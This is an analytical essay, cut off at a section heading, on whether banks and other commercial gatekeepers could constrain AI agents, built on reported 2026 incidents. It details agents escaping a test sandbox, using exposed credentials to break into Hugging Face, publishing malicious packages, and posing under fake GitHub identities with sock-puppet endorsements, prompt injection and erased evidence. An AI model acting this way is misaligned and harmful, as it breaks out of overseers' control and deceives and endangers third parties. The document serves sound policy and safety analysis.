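# Routes to power over the world that need no bank, seller or marketplace

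## What commercial gatekeepers check

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Companies sell agents that book travel, write software and handle correspondence. An agent doing this work deals with other parties, such as the shop that ships the goods, the bank that moves the payment and the cloud provider that rents out the computer. Each is a counterparty, meaning the other side of a deal, and each can refuse to deal. A bank, payment firm, seller or marketplace that can refuse an agent in this way is a commercial gatekeeper.

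Some writers on AI policy think these refusals would limit what a harmful agent could do, even one far more skilled than today's. Whether they are right depends on how much an agent can do without making a deal with anyone. The question became pressing in July 2026, when, according to OpenAI (2026), models under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026), the models also entered accounts at four other services using exposed credentials (passwords or access keys left readable on the public internet).

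### Capability and power

The argument rests on a distinction between capability and power drawn by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, likens AI to electricity and the internet and argues that people can keep control of it without technical breakthroughs. The following month, in *AGI is not a milestone*, they complained that discussions of AI risk conflate capability, "the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly", with power, "the ability to modify the environment". A tester can measure capability in a laboratory by setting a system problems, but such tests don't measure power, which depends on what access the system has, what resources it commands and who cooperates with it.

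Kapoor and Narayanan's example is a definition of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei first lists capabilities: proving unsolved theorems, writing very good novels and building difficult software from scratch. He then lists permissions: acting on the internet, giving directions to people, ordering materials and directing experiments. An agent may know exactly which part a machine needs, but it gets the part only if a supplier accepts the order. They make the same point about medicine. Whether an AI system can outdo a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets AI systems run large experiments on people, which Kapoor and Narayanan think it should not and will not do.

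Intelligence and power are distinct in human affairs too. Patel (2026) points out in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. But his power came from a state whose officials carried out his orders.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot get past them by improving its own design. For example, a model that doubles its score on a programming test has no more money than before. The position has held up as models have improved. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep rising quickly and very capable models to stay widely available. They therefore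 want a broad set of defences, of which alignment (making a model's aims match what people intend) is only one.

Kapoor and Narayanan describe the environment as something people design, which is accurate for a company deciding what its own agent may access. But an agent's environment also includes unsecured servers on the internet, which nobody chose to offer it. So power requires something besides capability, but it may not require a willing supplier.

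### The argument for gatekeeping

Peter Denton, who works on payments at the Bank of England, gives the fullest version of the commercial argument in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank's staff blog. He observes that most proposals for controlling AI apply early, to the chips that developers need to train large models. Chips are a good target because few firms make them and governments can detect and count them. But controlling chips does little about a model that already exists, and a trained model can become much more useful when someone connects it to tools. Money is one such tool. Denton argues that an agent could use it to hire people for tasks it cannot do, buy computing power to copy itself, or pay for advertisements that change what the public thinks of AI.

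Payments, like chips, can be controlled through a few large firms, which carry most transactions and can see and block them. Denton takes this idea from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who describe two effects: the "panopticon" effect, which is the ability to watch a network from its busiest points, and the "chokepoint" effect, which is the ability to cut others off there. The law already requires banks, card networks and exchanges to use both abilities against money launderers and people under sanctions. Denton would adapt these controls to agents by adding a register of the wallets they control, caps on their spending, alerts for unusual activity, and a power, prepared in advance, to cut them off in an emergency. Enforcement need not be perfect so long as it adds enough friction. Regulators can relax the rules if fears about agents prove overblown.

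Cryptocurrency is the obvious way to avoid these checks, and Denton concedes that an agent could hold a crypto wallet under a pseudonym. But he argues that most hiring and purchasing still goes through the regulated system, so the exchanges that convert crypto into ordinary money remain a place to check.

Denton's whole argument depends on the claim that "AI systems without financial access cannot act at a meaningful scale", which he limits to today's economy. His evidence shows that money would help an agent and is easy to monitor, but not that an agent without money can do little. Each of his three examples has an unpaid counterpart, since people can be persuaded to act without pay, computers can be hacked and anyone can post for free. The main objections to the gatekeeping argument start from these alternatives.

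### Checks and refusals

Banks check identity first. American Banker's *AI agents are going to test the limits of bank compliance* describes "know your customer", the long-standing practice of verifying that a person or company is who they claim to be. In the United States, banks must do this through a Customer Identification Program and Customer Due Diligence. An agent has no passport or company registration, so it cannot pass these checks in its own name. It has to act for a customer who has passed them, or pose as one. Some institutions are starting to allow agents to act for verified customers. The payments company Ant International has introduced a business account that agents can use within set permissions, as the payments news outlet PYMNTS reported in *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026). PYMNTS's *Hong Kong Tests 'Know Your Agent' Controls in Payment Workflows*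 (2026) describes trials in Hong Kong of methods for identifying the agent as well as the customer behind it.

Retailers and payment firms care more about whether the payment is good, and when an agent is buying, they also have to know whether the cardholder authorised it. Fortune (2026) describes a reliable way to check. The company that provides the agent would write a digitally signed record of which user account approved the task, which agent received the authority and what the task was. The signature would let the shop detect tampering. The company would also turn the user's request into limits that other systems can enforce, such as a ban on passing the authority to buy to another agent. Parts of this exist. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Building the Agentic Economy* lists payment systems for agents that Visa, Mastercard, PayPal, Stripe and Google launched between April and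 September 2025, though agents still lacked a single credential that would prove identity and authority to pay at any merchant.

Cloud sellers usually want a working payment card before they rent out a machine of any size, and they can suspend the machine later. A marketplace can turn a seller away at registration, take down a listing, or withhold the proceeds after a sale.

All of these firms look for signs of fraud, and agents make this harder. According to the trade magazine Digital Transactions, banks cannot reliably tell a customer from an agent acting for that customer. Their fraud models were trained on years of human behaviour and may block honest customers or allow activity that the bank should have stopped.

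As for timing, a bank can refuse when someone opens an account, when someone logs in, when someone tries to move money, or after the fact. October 2026 supplied cases of the last three:

- Royal Bank of Canada decided to keep third-party personal agents out of online banking altogether, citing fraud risks (PYMNTS, *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks* (2026)).
- JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab drew the line at transfers. Authorised connections may still read a customer's balance, but outside agents may not move the money, and Schwab was blocking Meta's agent Muse dozens of times a week (PYMNTS, *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026)).
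- Large US banks were finding and removing unauthorised agents that were already taking actions inside customers' accounts (PYMNTS, *Banks Crack Down on Unauthorized AI Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts* (2026)).

This is good evidence that gatekeepers will refuse agents they recognise, but also evidence that they can be slow to recognise them. When Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that unvetted agents were getting into US bank accounts, the banks were still rushing to contain the risk. Blocks of this kind probably work best on agents that don't try to look human.

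### Inputs and where they come from

Whether an agent faces one of these checks depends on what inputs its activity needs and where it gets them. Most inputs are one of six kinds: computing power, access to systems, an account, human help, money and physical goods. An agent can get an input in four ways.

An agent may need no supplier for an input, as when it writes a text itself or copies facts from a public web page. It may use a free supplier, such as a mail service that gives a mailbox to anyone who fills in a form. It may use someone else's account, either borrowed or stolen. Or it may buy the input as a customer in its own right, with money it controls.

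An agent faces a payment check only when it makes the purchase itself. If there is no supplier, nobody can check anything. A free supplier has no payment to examine, although it may want a phone number. If the agent uses someone else's account, there may well be a payment check, but the owner passes it, not the agent. In a mild example that Denton retells, a Washington Post journalist found that OpenAI's agent Operator had spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking for confirmation. The agent had exceeded its instructions, but the shop had an order from a real customer whose payment was good, so it had no commercial reason to refuse.

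Take a small task: sending an email to a thousand strangers. The agent can go about it cheaply or as a paying customer.

| Input | Free route | Paid route |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power to run the agent | The user's subscription to an AI service (someone else's account) | A rented server (own purchase) |
| Access to the recipients, in the form of addresses | Public web pages (no supplier) | A list from a data broker (own purchase) |
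| An account to send from | A free mailbox (free supplier) | A bulk-mail service (own purchase) |
| Money | None | Funds in an account or wallet at a bank or payment firm |
| Human help, physical goods | None | None |

The free route is slower. Free mail services limit how many messages a user can send daily, so the agent would need several days or several mailboxes. If the service requires a code sent to a phone, the agent also needs a phone number, which it may have to buy unless the user lends one. Given enough time, though, the agent could reach all thousand people without paying anyone.

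Coverage measures the difference. If an activity needs *n* inputs and commercial gatekeepers could stop it at *k* of them, its coverage is *k*/*n*. On the paid route, the agent needs four inputs and has to get each from a firm that can refuse to deal with it, so coverage is 4/4. On the free route, it needs three inputs and buys none of them, so coverage is 0/3. Because coverage describes a single route, it is a poor guide to whether gatekeepers can keep the agent from its goal. For example, a data broker's refusal doesn't stop the agent if the same addresses are on public web pages. Coverage also counts every input equally, although a single refusal can end the activity when the input is indispensable and has no other source.

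An agent that uses only free services still faces some checks from commercial gatekeepers. A mail provider can close the agent's mailbox even though it never sold the agent anything. It probably will once enough recipients mark the messages as spam, though many of the messages will have arrived by then.

An account that belongs to someone else depends on that person's commercial relationship with a firm. The AI company can suspend the user's subscription if it notices the mailing. If the account is stolen, the owner may change the password after an unexpected bill, and the agent loses access if the owner stops paying. A wider count, which includes every firm that could cut the agent off after noticing a problem, would therefore give 2/3 for the free route, since only the public addresses are beyond a firm's reach. The narrow count includes only firms that could refuse to deal with the agent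 in the first place.

Applying this to a real incident requires asking what the agent used, who supplied it, whether anyone was paid, and what stopped the agent. Payment needs a separate question because an account's owner may be paying for an agent's work without knowing it. What stopped the agent matters most for the gatekeeping argument. The case supports Denton if a bank or seller ended the activity by refusing to deal, but if a security team removed the agent or its developer switched it off, a different defence worked.

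## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

Agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, describes what the agents used and where they found it, often with times to the minute. The company calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking anyone without authorisation. The report records no payment by the agents, but they ran throughout on computing power that OpenAI supplied and paid for, so the case is weaker evidence about an agent that has to support itself.

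### The test

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, as it does before a release to decide what safeguards a model needs. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must use a particular weakness in a program to get a hidden piece of text, called the flag. OpenAI ran the models without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to see the most the models could do.

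Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released publicly that month, played a smaller part.

Some of the tasks are probably impossible. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents rarely gave up. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of them had already obtained the right flag by cheating. But some had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check whether they had used the intended weakness, so they kept looking for a way to pass that check. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts datasets as well as models, might hold something useful. OpenAI's version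 of the grader never checked whether agents had used the intended weakness, and the attack did not improve their scores.

The agents wanted files, which an intruder can copy without anyone agreeing to hand them over. The case generalises less well to agents that want physical goods, such as laboratory equipment, which somebody would still need to ship.

### From 8 to 21 July

On 8 July, the agents escaped a test environment that OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet. They had also found a way to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had intended them to work separately. About 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three researchers, from the AI evaluation group METR and the safety organisation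 Redwood Research, examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices.

On 9 July agents took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open on the internet without a login. The application ran CyberGym, a related hacking test, and the agent that found it was looking for solutions. There were none, but the agents could use the machine as a base for reaching other systems. That evening an agent found a credential in a public archive of pasted text. The credential gave access to someone's account at a storage platform that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1", and within 45 minutes agents were uploading files there.

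On the morning of 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face. All 14 worked and allowed uploading as well as reading. The agent posted them on the message board.

The break-in itself began on Saturday, 11 July. Agents used their access and security flaws in Hugging Face's systems to obtain some of the company's internal credentials and then run commands on its production servers, which serve its real users. Less than 13 hours after the first command, they had administrator-level access in more than one cluster (a group of servers managed as one system). Over the rest of the weekend, they collected credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging. They downloaded a 731-megabyte private file about CyberGym from a user's account. On 13 July, they copied source code and proposed a change to one of the company's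 private code repositories, but the change never went into use.

By the end, the agents had run code on 41 production workers, the server processes that handle uploaded datasets. They had also gained full control of at least one production machine and administrator-level access to a connected cluster, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026), an online replay of the attack, contains 17,613 logged actions. The true number may be higher, because the company could count only the actions it recovered.

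The agents did less with this access than they could have. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the actions failed. She quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agents ran every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. The only customer content they opened was five datasets with apparent links to ExploitGym or CyberGym, according to Hugging Face's timeline, which is quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

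Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. It didn't yet know whose agents had done it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the agents could have been using either a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its rules or an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe.

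On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about odd activity inside its own network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and started shutting the test down. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files in the Organization 1 account and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and its investigators had also found the same storage account and the address of an OpenAI server. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

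### What the agents used outside OpenAI

| What the agents used | What for | Who supplied it | Kind of supply | Payment by the agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials, found in a public dataset | Reading and uploading on Hugging Face | Users whose credentials were public | Someone else's account | None recorded |
| A storage account at Organization 1 | Keeping files, tools and further credentials | The account's owner, unknowingly | Someone else's account | None recorded |
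| An unprotected application hosted on Modal | A base for reaching other systems | A customer of Modal, unknowingly | Someone else's account | None recorded |
| Screenshot, paste and web-testing services | Passing requests and results across the internet | The services' operators | Free supplier | None recorded |
| Public datasets on Hugging Face | Leaving commands and collecting the output | Hugging Face, as host | Free supplier, reached through someone else's account | None recorded |

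OpenAI doesn't explicitly say that the agents spent nothing, but its timeline contains no purchase, and the table lists nothing they would have had to buy. They may have cost other people money. The customer on Modal, for instance, was responsible for a machine that agents used for days, though OpenAI doesn't say whether this added to anyone's bill.

The Modal application doesn't quite fit "someone else's account", because the agents took control of a computer the customer was already renting and never logged in as the customer. Security specialists call a computer that someone controls without its owner's permission a compromised machine. For the gatekeeping argument, it is equivalent to a borrowed account, because the customer had dealt with the seller before any agent appeared.

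Hugging Face hosts public datasets for free, but uploading one requires an account. The agents seem to have had no account of their own, so they probably used the exposed credentials here too.

Agents also used the machine on Modal, on a smaller scale, to query other companies' services with credentials that had been public before the incident. OpenAI's technical report describes only one of the four accounts that agents entered at other services in any detail, the one at Organization 1.

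### Exposed credentials

Two of the five inputs were credentials that people had left in public, and a third, the datasets, probably depended on those credentials. Such a credential is usually a long string of characters that a program sends in place of a password. The service that receives it treats the sender as the account's owner. People expose credentials by accident, for example when they publish code or data without noticing that it contains a working credential.

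Unlike money, which is gone once spent, an exposed credential still works after an agent copies it, so agents without money can share one. After one agent found the 14 Hugging Face credentials, hundreds of others, including agents that started later, could use them without anyone approving the sharing. The credentials work until the owner or the service cancels them.

Exposed credentials also don't seem hard to find. The July incident was the third time in two months that OpenAI's agents had used exposed Hugging Face credentials. On 13 May an agent that needed a missing file tried to get it with a credential that was already public. On 26 May agents found six more and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face and run a small web application there. OpenAI has found no evidence that the May activity was connected to the break-in.

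Agents sometimes asked for permission. On 26 May they also requested access to two restricted datasets on Hugging Face. The data's owner can refuse such a request or leave it unanswered. An agent with a working credential doesn't need to ask anyone, unless that account is also barred from the data.

### Who could have refused

Modal could have shut down the hijacked application if it had noticed the intruders, but it had no commercial reason to do so beforehand because its customer was genuine. Modal's separation between customers held, and on 29 July Hugging Face amended its account of the incident to clarify that Modal's own infrastructure was not compromised. The customer was better placed to keep the agents out, since requiring a login on the application would have given them at least one obstacle to overcome.

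Organization 1 was in much the same position. The platform's operator could have suspended the account when unfamiliar files appeared, but the agents used it from 9 to 13 July. They appeared to be an existing user with a valid credential. The operators of the free services had even less information, because each saw only a fragment of the activity, such as a request for a picture of a web page, and had no customer to identify or payment to examine.

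Hugging Face had the most opportunities to stop the agents. The 14 credentials were in a dataset on its own site, so it could have searched for them and cancelled them before an agent found them. It could also have removed the datasets that carried commands. The agents ignored a warning from the company, according to Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, which outside researchers published on 25 September from traces the agents had left in public.

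Sign-up checks are one kind of refusal that does seem to have worked. After finding the credentials, agents tried to open new accounts, and OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it had not seen any of them succeed. Swarm traces adds that the agents tried to build software to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to stop bots from signing up. This is good evidence that sign-up checks can stop quite capable agents. The checks made little difference in July, because a check on new users doesn't stop someone who has an existing user's credential.

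If the five rows of the table are the inputs, coverage was 0/5 on the narrow count, because the agents could get every input without a firm accepting them as customers. On the wider count it was 5/5. The firms could all have acted, but only after detecting the agents. Stricter payment checks would not have helped them detect the agents, because there were no payments to check.

Hugging Face, the victim, met the clearest refusal by a seller in the incident. It wanted AI models to help analyse the attack, which meant giving them thousands of real attack commands. It first tried commercial models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Their safety rules blocked much of the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The attacking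 agents were not blocked this way because OpenAI had turned its filters off for the test.

### What stopped the agents

The attack weakened considerably before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish. Hugging Face cut off the rest on 13 July. Its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort serious warnings from routine ones, had flagged the break-in. Staff fixed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled the stolen credentials. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend may have slowed its response.

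Hugging Face could protect only its own systems, and the agents were still running. Over the following days they turned to OpenAI's network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. Their activity continued until 19 July, when OpenAI began ending the ExploitGym runs. By 20 July it had blocked new runs. On 25 July it stopped all use of the research model, which it later encrypted and made inaccessible to its researchers.

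OpenAI could have acted sooner. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents taking the ExploitGym test, but the on-call team advised there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after an outage, another team found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. That team took the service offline and fixed the flaw it knew about, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

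Hugging Face's security team ended the attack, and OpenAI shut down the agents. Neither did so by refusing a sale, and no bank or payment firm was involved.

### OpenAI supplied the computing power

However, the agents never had to find computers to run on, because OpenAI provided and paid for them. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than its commercial products allow. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to join the message board. This was an expensive way to attack anyone, since hundreds of agents ran for days and most of their actions failed.

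An agent without a sponsor would have to get that computing power itself. If it rented machines, it would face the cloud seller's payment checks. If it bought access to a model from an AI company, that company could watch for misuse. The agents in the July incident could do without money partly because their developer paid for their computing, so the incident weakens Denton's argument about financial access least on this point.

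OpenAI's computers are therefore a sixth input, and they belong under "someone else's account". That leaves coverage in July at 0/6. For an agent that had to rent the same machines, coverage would have been 1/6, but a refusal to rent them would have ended everything else. The agents could have looked for another storage account or paste service, but they had nowhere else to run. They used the hijacked machine on Modal to launch attacks and relay traffic, while the models themselves stayed on OpenAI's systems. Once OpenAI ended the runs, any credentials the agents still held were useless to them. Researchers have begun to test whether an agent could escape this dependence by copying itself onto hacked machines.

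The AI company is also a seller, and may be the most important one here. OpenAI's customers get its models with the safeguards on. When OpenAI later gave its models ExploitGym tasks under the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses, their tendency to break into systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold. A second model that reviews an agent's riskier steps would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the July runs that OpenAI tried it on. These are preliminary results from a company testing its own product after an embarrassing failure, but they make it likely that an ordinary customer would have found the attack much harder to repeat.

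That protection depends on the most capable models being available only as a service. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. Someone who downloads such a model can run it without the developer's filters, as Hugging Face did for a good purpose. They would still have to own, rent or take over the machines to run it on.

A sponsor is also easier to hold responsible than an agent. After the incident, Schneier on Security asked why the United States was not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The blog compared the case to the Morris worm, a program that escaped from an experiment in 1988 and spread across the early internet. A prosecution may be hard, since nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the break-in. But the prospect of one gives a developer a reason to supervise its agents,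 whether or not the agents can pay.

### Anthropic's three cases

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found six in which its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic published these findings on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and the Associated Press covered them the next day in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026). In the same month, agents in a UK government test also went beyond what their testers had authorised.

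Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open after a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment. The models therefore reached real systems without escaping from anything. They had orders to break into a fictional target and often took the real systems to be part of the exercise. As in OpenAI's case, the developer supplied the computing power.

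In two of the three cases, the model needed very little from anyone else. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Over four runs, it obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. It recognised in every run that the company was real and continued anyway. In the other, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, partly with credentials that the application exposed. It then concluded that the target was real and stopped on its own.

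The remaining case, with Claude Mythos 5, is closer to a test of commercial gatekeeping, because the model tried to buy something. It was trying to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. It needed an email address to open an account, and the first email services it tried required a phone number. It looked for a free number and found none, then tried several ways of getting money to pay for one, all of which failed. Finally it found a free email provider that let it sign up, opened the PyPI account and uploaded the package.

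Anthropic doesn't explain why the model's attempts to get money failed, so it isn't clear that a bank or payment firm refused it. Having no money ruled out only the paid route. The model needed just one mailbox, and some didn't require a phone number. A requirement like this can stop an agent only if every supplier imposes it, including the free ones.

PyPI was also a free supplier. Its automatic security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to scan them for malware. The model collected that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems.

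The earliest incident dated from April, but Anthropic found the incidents only after it began its review on 23 July, when it also halted all its hacking tests. By the time it published its findings, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

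## Fake contributors to open-source software

Anyone can publish a new package on PyPI, as Claude Mythos 5 did, but few people install software from an unknown author. An attacker who wants to reach many computers does better to tamper with a program that people already use, which is called a supply-chain attack. If the program is open source, meaning that anyone may read, copy and modify its code, the attacker can propose the change to a maintainer, who decides which code changes enter the project. A maintainer can turn an agent away just as a bank can, but seldom asks for money or proof of identity.

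### How strangers get code accepted

Many open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, a site that gives free accounts to the public. A stranger who wants to fix a bug copies the code, changes the copy and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the original. Automatic tests usually check that the program still works. A maintainer then reads the changed lines, may ask for corrections, and either merges the change or closes the request. Merged code goes into the next release, which some users' computers install automatically.

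Contributors normally work for free, maintainers are often volunteers, and the licence lets everyone use the software at no charge. Contributors may use invented names, and many honest ones do, so a maintainer judges a stranger by the code and by the stranger's record, such as earlier changes that worked and sensible answers to questions. A careful maintainer reads a newcomer's change closely, but someone with a long record may get a quicker review and eventually the right to merge changes without asking.

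Building a good record takes months of competent work, which deters most attackers. This work is probably less of an obstacle to AI agents, because they can write competent code quickly and contribute to many projects at once. An attacker can also try to skip it through social engineering, by deceiving or pressuring someone into giving access or approval.

### The attempt in July 2026

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, an agent tried social engineering on real maintainers during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs, divided among seven models, of a hacking exercise in which agents had to find a flag inside a simulated company network. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that the exercise didn't allow for. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took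 the other two.

Most of the 17 came from a single agent. After its permitted attempts had failed, it noticed that a machine in the test network was contacting GitHub, according to Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*. The agent guessed that the machine downloaded software from there, searched for the source project, and settled on one unconnected to the test. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) traces the mistake to coincidences, such as a project name that matched a keyword in the exercise. The agent planned to get malicious code into the project and take control of the machine once it updated itself. The plan could not have worked, but if the maintainer had merged the code, it would have compromised other people who worked on the project or later downloaded it.

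The agent researched two developers and used their past activity to estimate when its target would be online. Its pull request combined a working bug fix with hidden malicious code. It also emailed both developers under invented names, sent them files, and planted a prompt injection, hidden text meant to make someone's AI coding assistant follow an attacker's instructions.

Then a GitHub user with no role in the test warned publicly that the code was malicious. The agent denied it, then used a second account to pose as a user of the software who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. It timed the second account's comment to appear a few minutes after the denial so that it would look independent, according to the agent's reasoning, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes from AISI's technical report. The agent's first account then thanked the second for its "independent verification".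 Meanwhile, the agent rewrote the history of its changes to remove the evidence. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that it swapped in a new malicious version while claiming to have corrected an accident.

The maintainer refused the code and closed the request. The user who gave the warning had tested the code in an isolated environment, which the agent could briefly access. AISI has found no real-world harm, but it concedes that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

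The agent had spent 34 hours on the attempt, and it considered continuing under a new identity. Refusals by maintainers are vulnerable to this because a maintainer has only an account name, which the agent can replace for free. A bank that turns away a customer has usually seen a passport or a company registration and can recognise the customer next time.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs within an hour. AISI later told GitHub what the agents had done. GitHub confirmed that some of these actions broke its terms of service, helped remove what the agents had left on the site, and worked with AISI to notify the users the agents had contacted. By then the maintainer had refused the code.

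### What the agent used

| What the agent used | What for | Who supplied it | Kind of supply | Payment by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power and the model | Running for 34 hours | AISI and Anthropic | Someone else's account | None |
| Public profiles and activity records | Researching the developers | Nobody in particular | No supplier | None |
| GitHub accounts | Proposing the code and vouching for it | GitHub | Free supplier | None reported |
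| Email and file-transfer services | Contacting the developers | The services' operators | Probably free suppliers | None reported |
| Tor | Hiding its connection | Volunteers | Free supplier | None |
| A proxy service, which relays internet traffic | Getting past GitHub's sign-up checks | The service's operator | Probably a free supplier | None reported |
| A maintainer's approval | Getting the code into the project | The maintainer, who refused | Free supplier | None |

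On the narrow count, coverage was 0/7, or 1/7 if the agent had to buy the proxy service. On the wider count, it was 4/7, because firms ran the computing, accounts, messaging and proxy and could have withdrawn them. GitHub was the only one of these firms whose checks seem to have slowed the agent. Its CAPTCHA stopped the agent when it tried to register through Tor, but according to The Hacker News, no puzzle appeared when it tried through the proxy.

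OpenAI saw no agent succeed in opening a new account during the Hugging Face break-in, but in AISI's test GPT-5.6 Sol solved four CAPTCHAs and registered with six providers of internet addressing and connection services, iTnews reports. So sign-up checks stop some capable agents on some sites, but an agent that gets an account can share it with others. In another run, a Mythos 5 agent published the login details of its own GitHub account so that other agents in the test could use it. According to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*, agents in separate runs found one another through GitHub and began to cooperate, and one of them wrote rules for the rest.

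The agent lacked the maintainer's approval. Unlike the agents that broke into Hugging Face, it needed someone's consent, but the maintainer was a volunteer who was not selling anything and had no reason to check whether it could pay. A larger budget would have done little for the agent unless it offered a bribe.

### How much the test can show

Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), a count that also appears in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (about 3%), and the other five models in none of their 44 runs. With so few runs, the true rate for Mythos 5 could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%, by the usual 95% standard. That range assumes the runs were independent, but some agents used accounts that others had left behind.

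The clean results from the other five models are also weak evidence. If their 44 runs were split evenly, each model had about nine. A model that misbehaved in one run out of five would still show no misbehavior in nine runs about 13% of the time.

The action counts, 17 to 2, are an even poorer basis for comparing Mythos 5 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of the 17 actions were steps in one agent's plan, and The Hacker News points out that AISI has not established that it tested the two models under the same conditions.

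The conditions were also unusually permissive, because AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and turned off the models' safety filters. Willison finds the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given both. In a number of runs, mistaken instructions made the agent believe that it could not solve the task without breaking its limits. AISI thinks this probably pushed the models towards more extreme methods, though some agents acted the same way when their instructions were correct. The test therefore shows that a current model can do this without anyone telling it to deceive people, but it gives little idea of how often an ordinary customer's agent would.

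AISI then tried to measure the behaviour more systematically. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, most of them several times. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts, and the researchers counted how often the model then attacked an outsider's software. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The rate was 1% or less for Claude Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5.

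These rates come from many more runs, but the scenarios were built to recreate the temptation. GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet. The newer Anthropic models often suspected that their alignment was being tested, which may be the only reason they behaved better than Mythos 5.

When they held back, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, while the other five models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. In one run, Mythos 5 gave up on the idea because it could not get an email account and a CAPTCHA blocked it from joining GitHub. Sign-up checks on free services may therefore prevent a fair number of attacks by models that have no other reason to stop. But an AI model simulated the internet in these tests, so the tests did not measure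 how well the real checks work.

### Whether the agent thought the people were real

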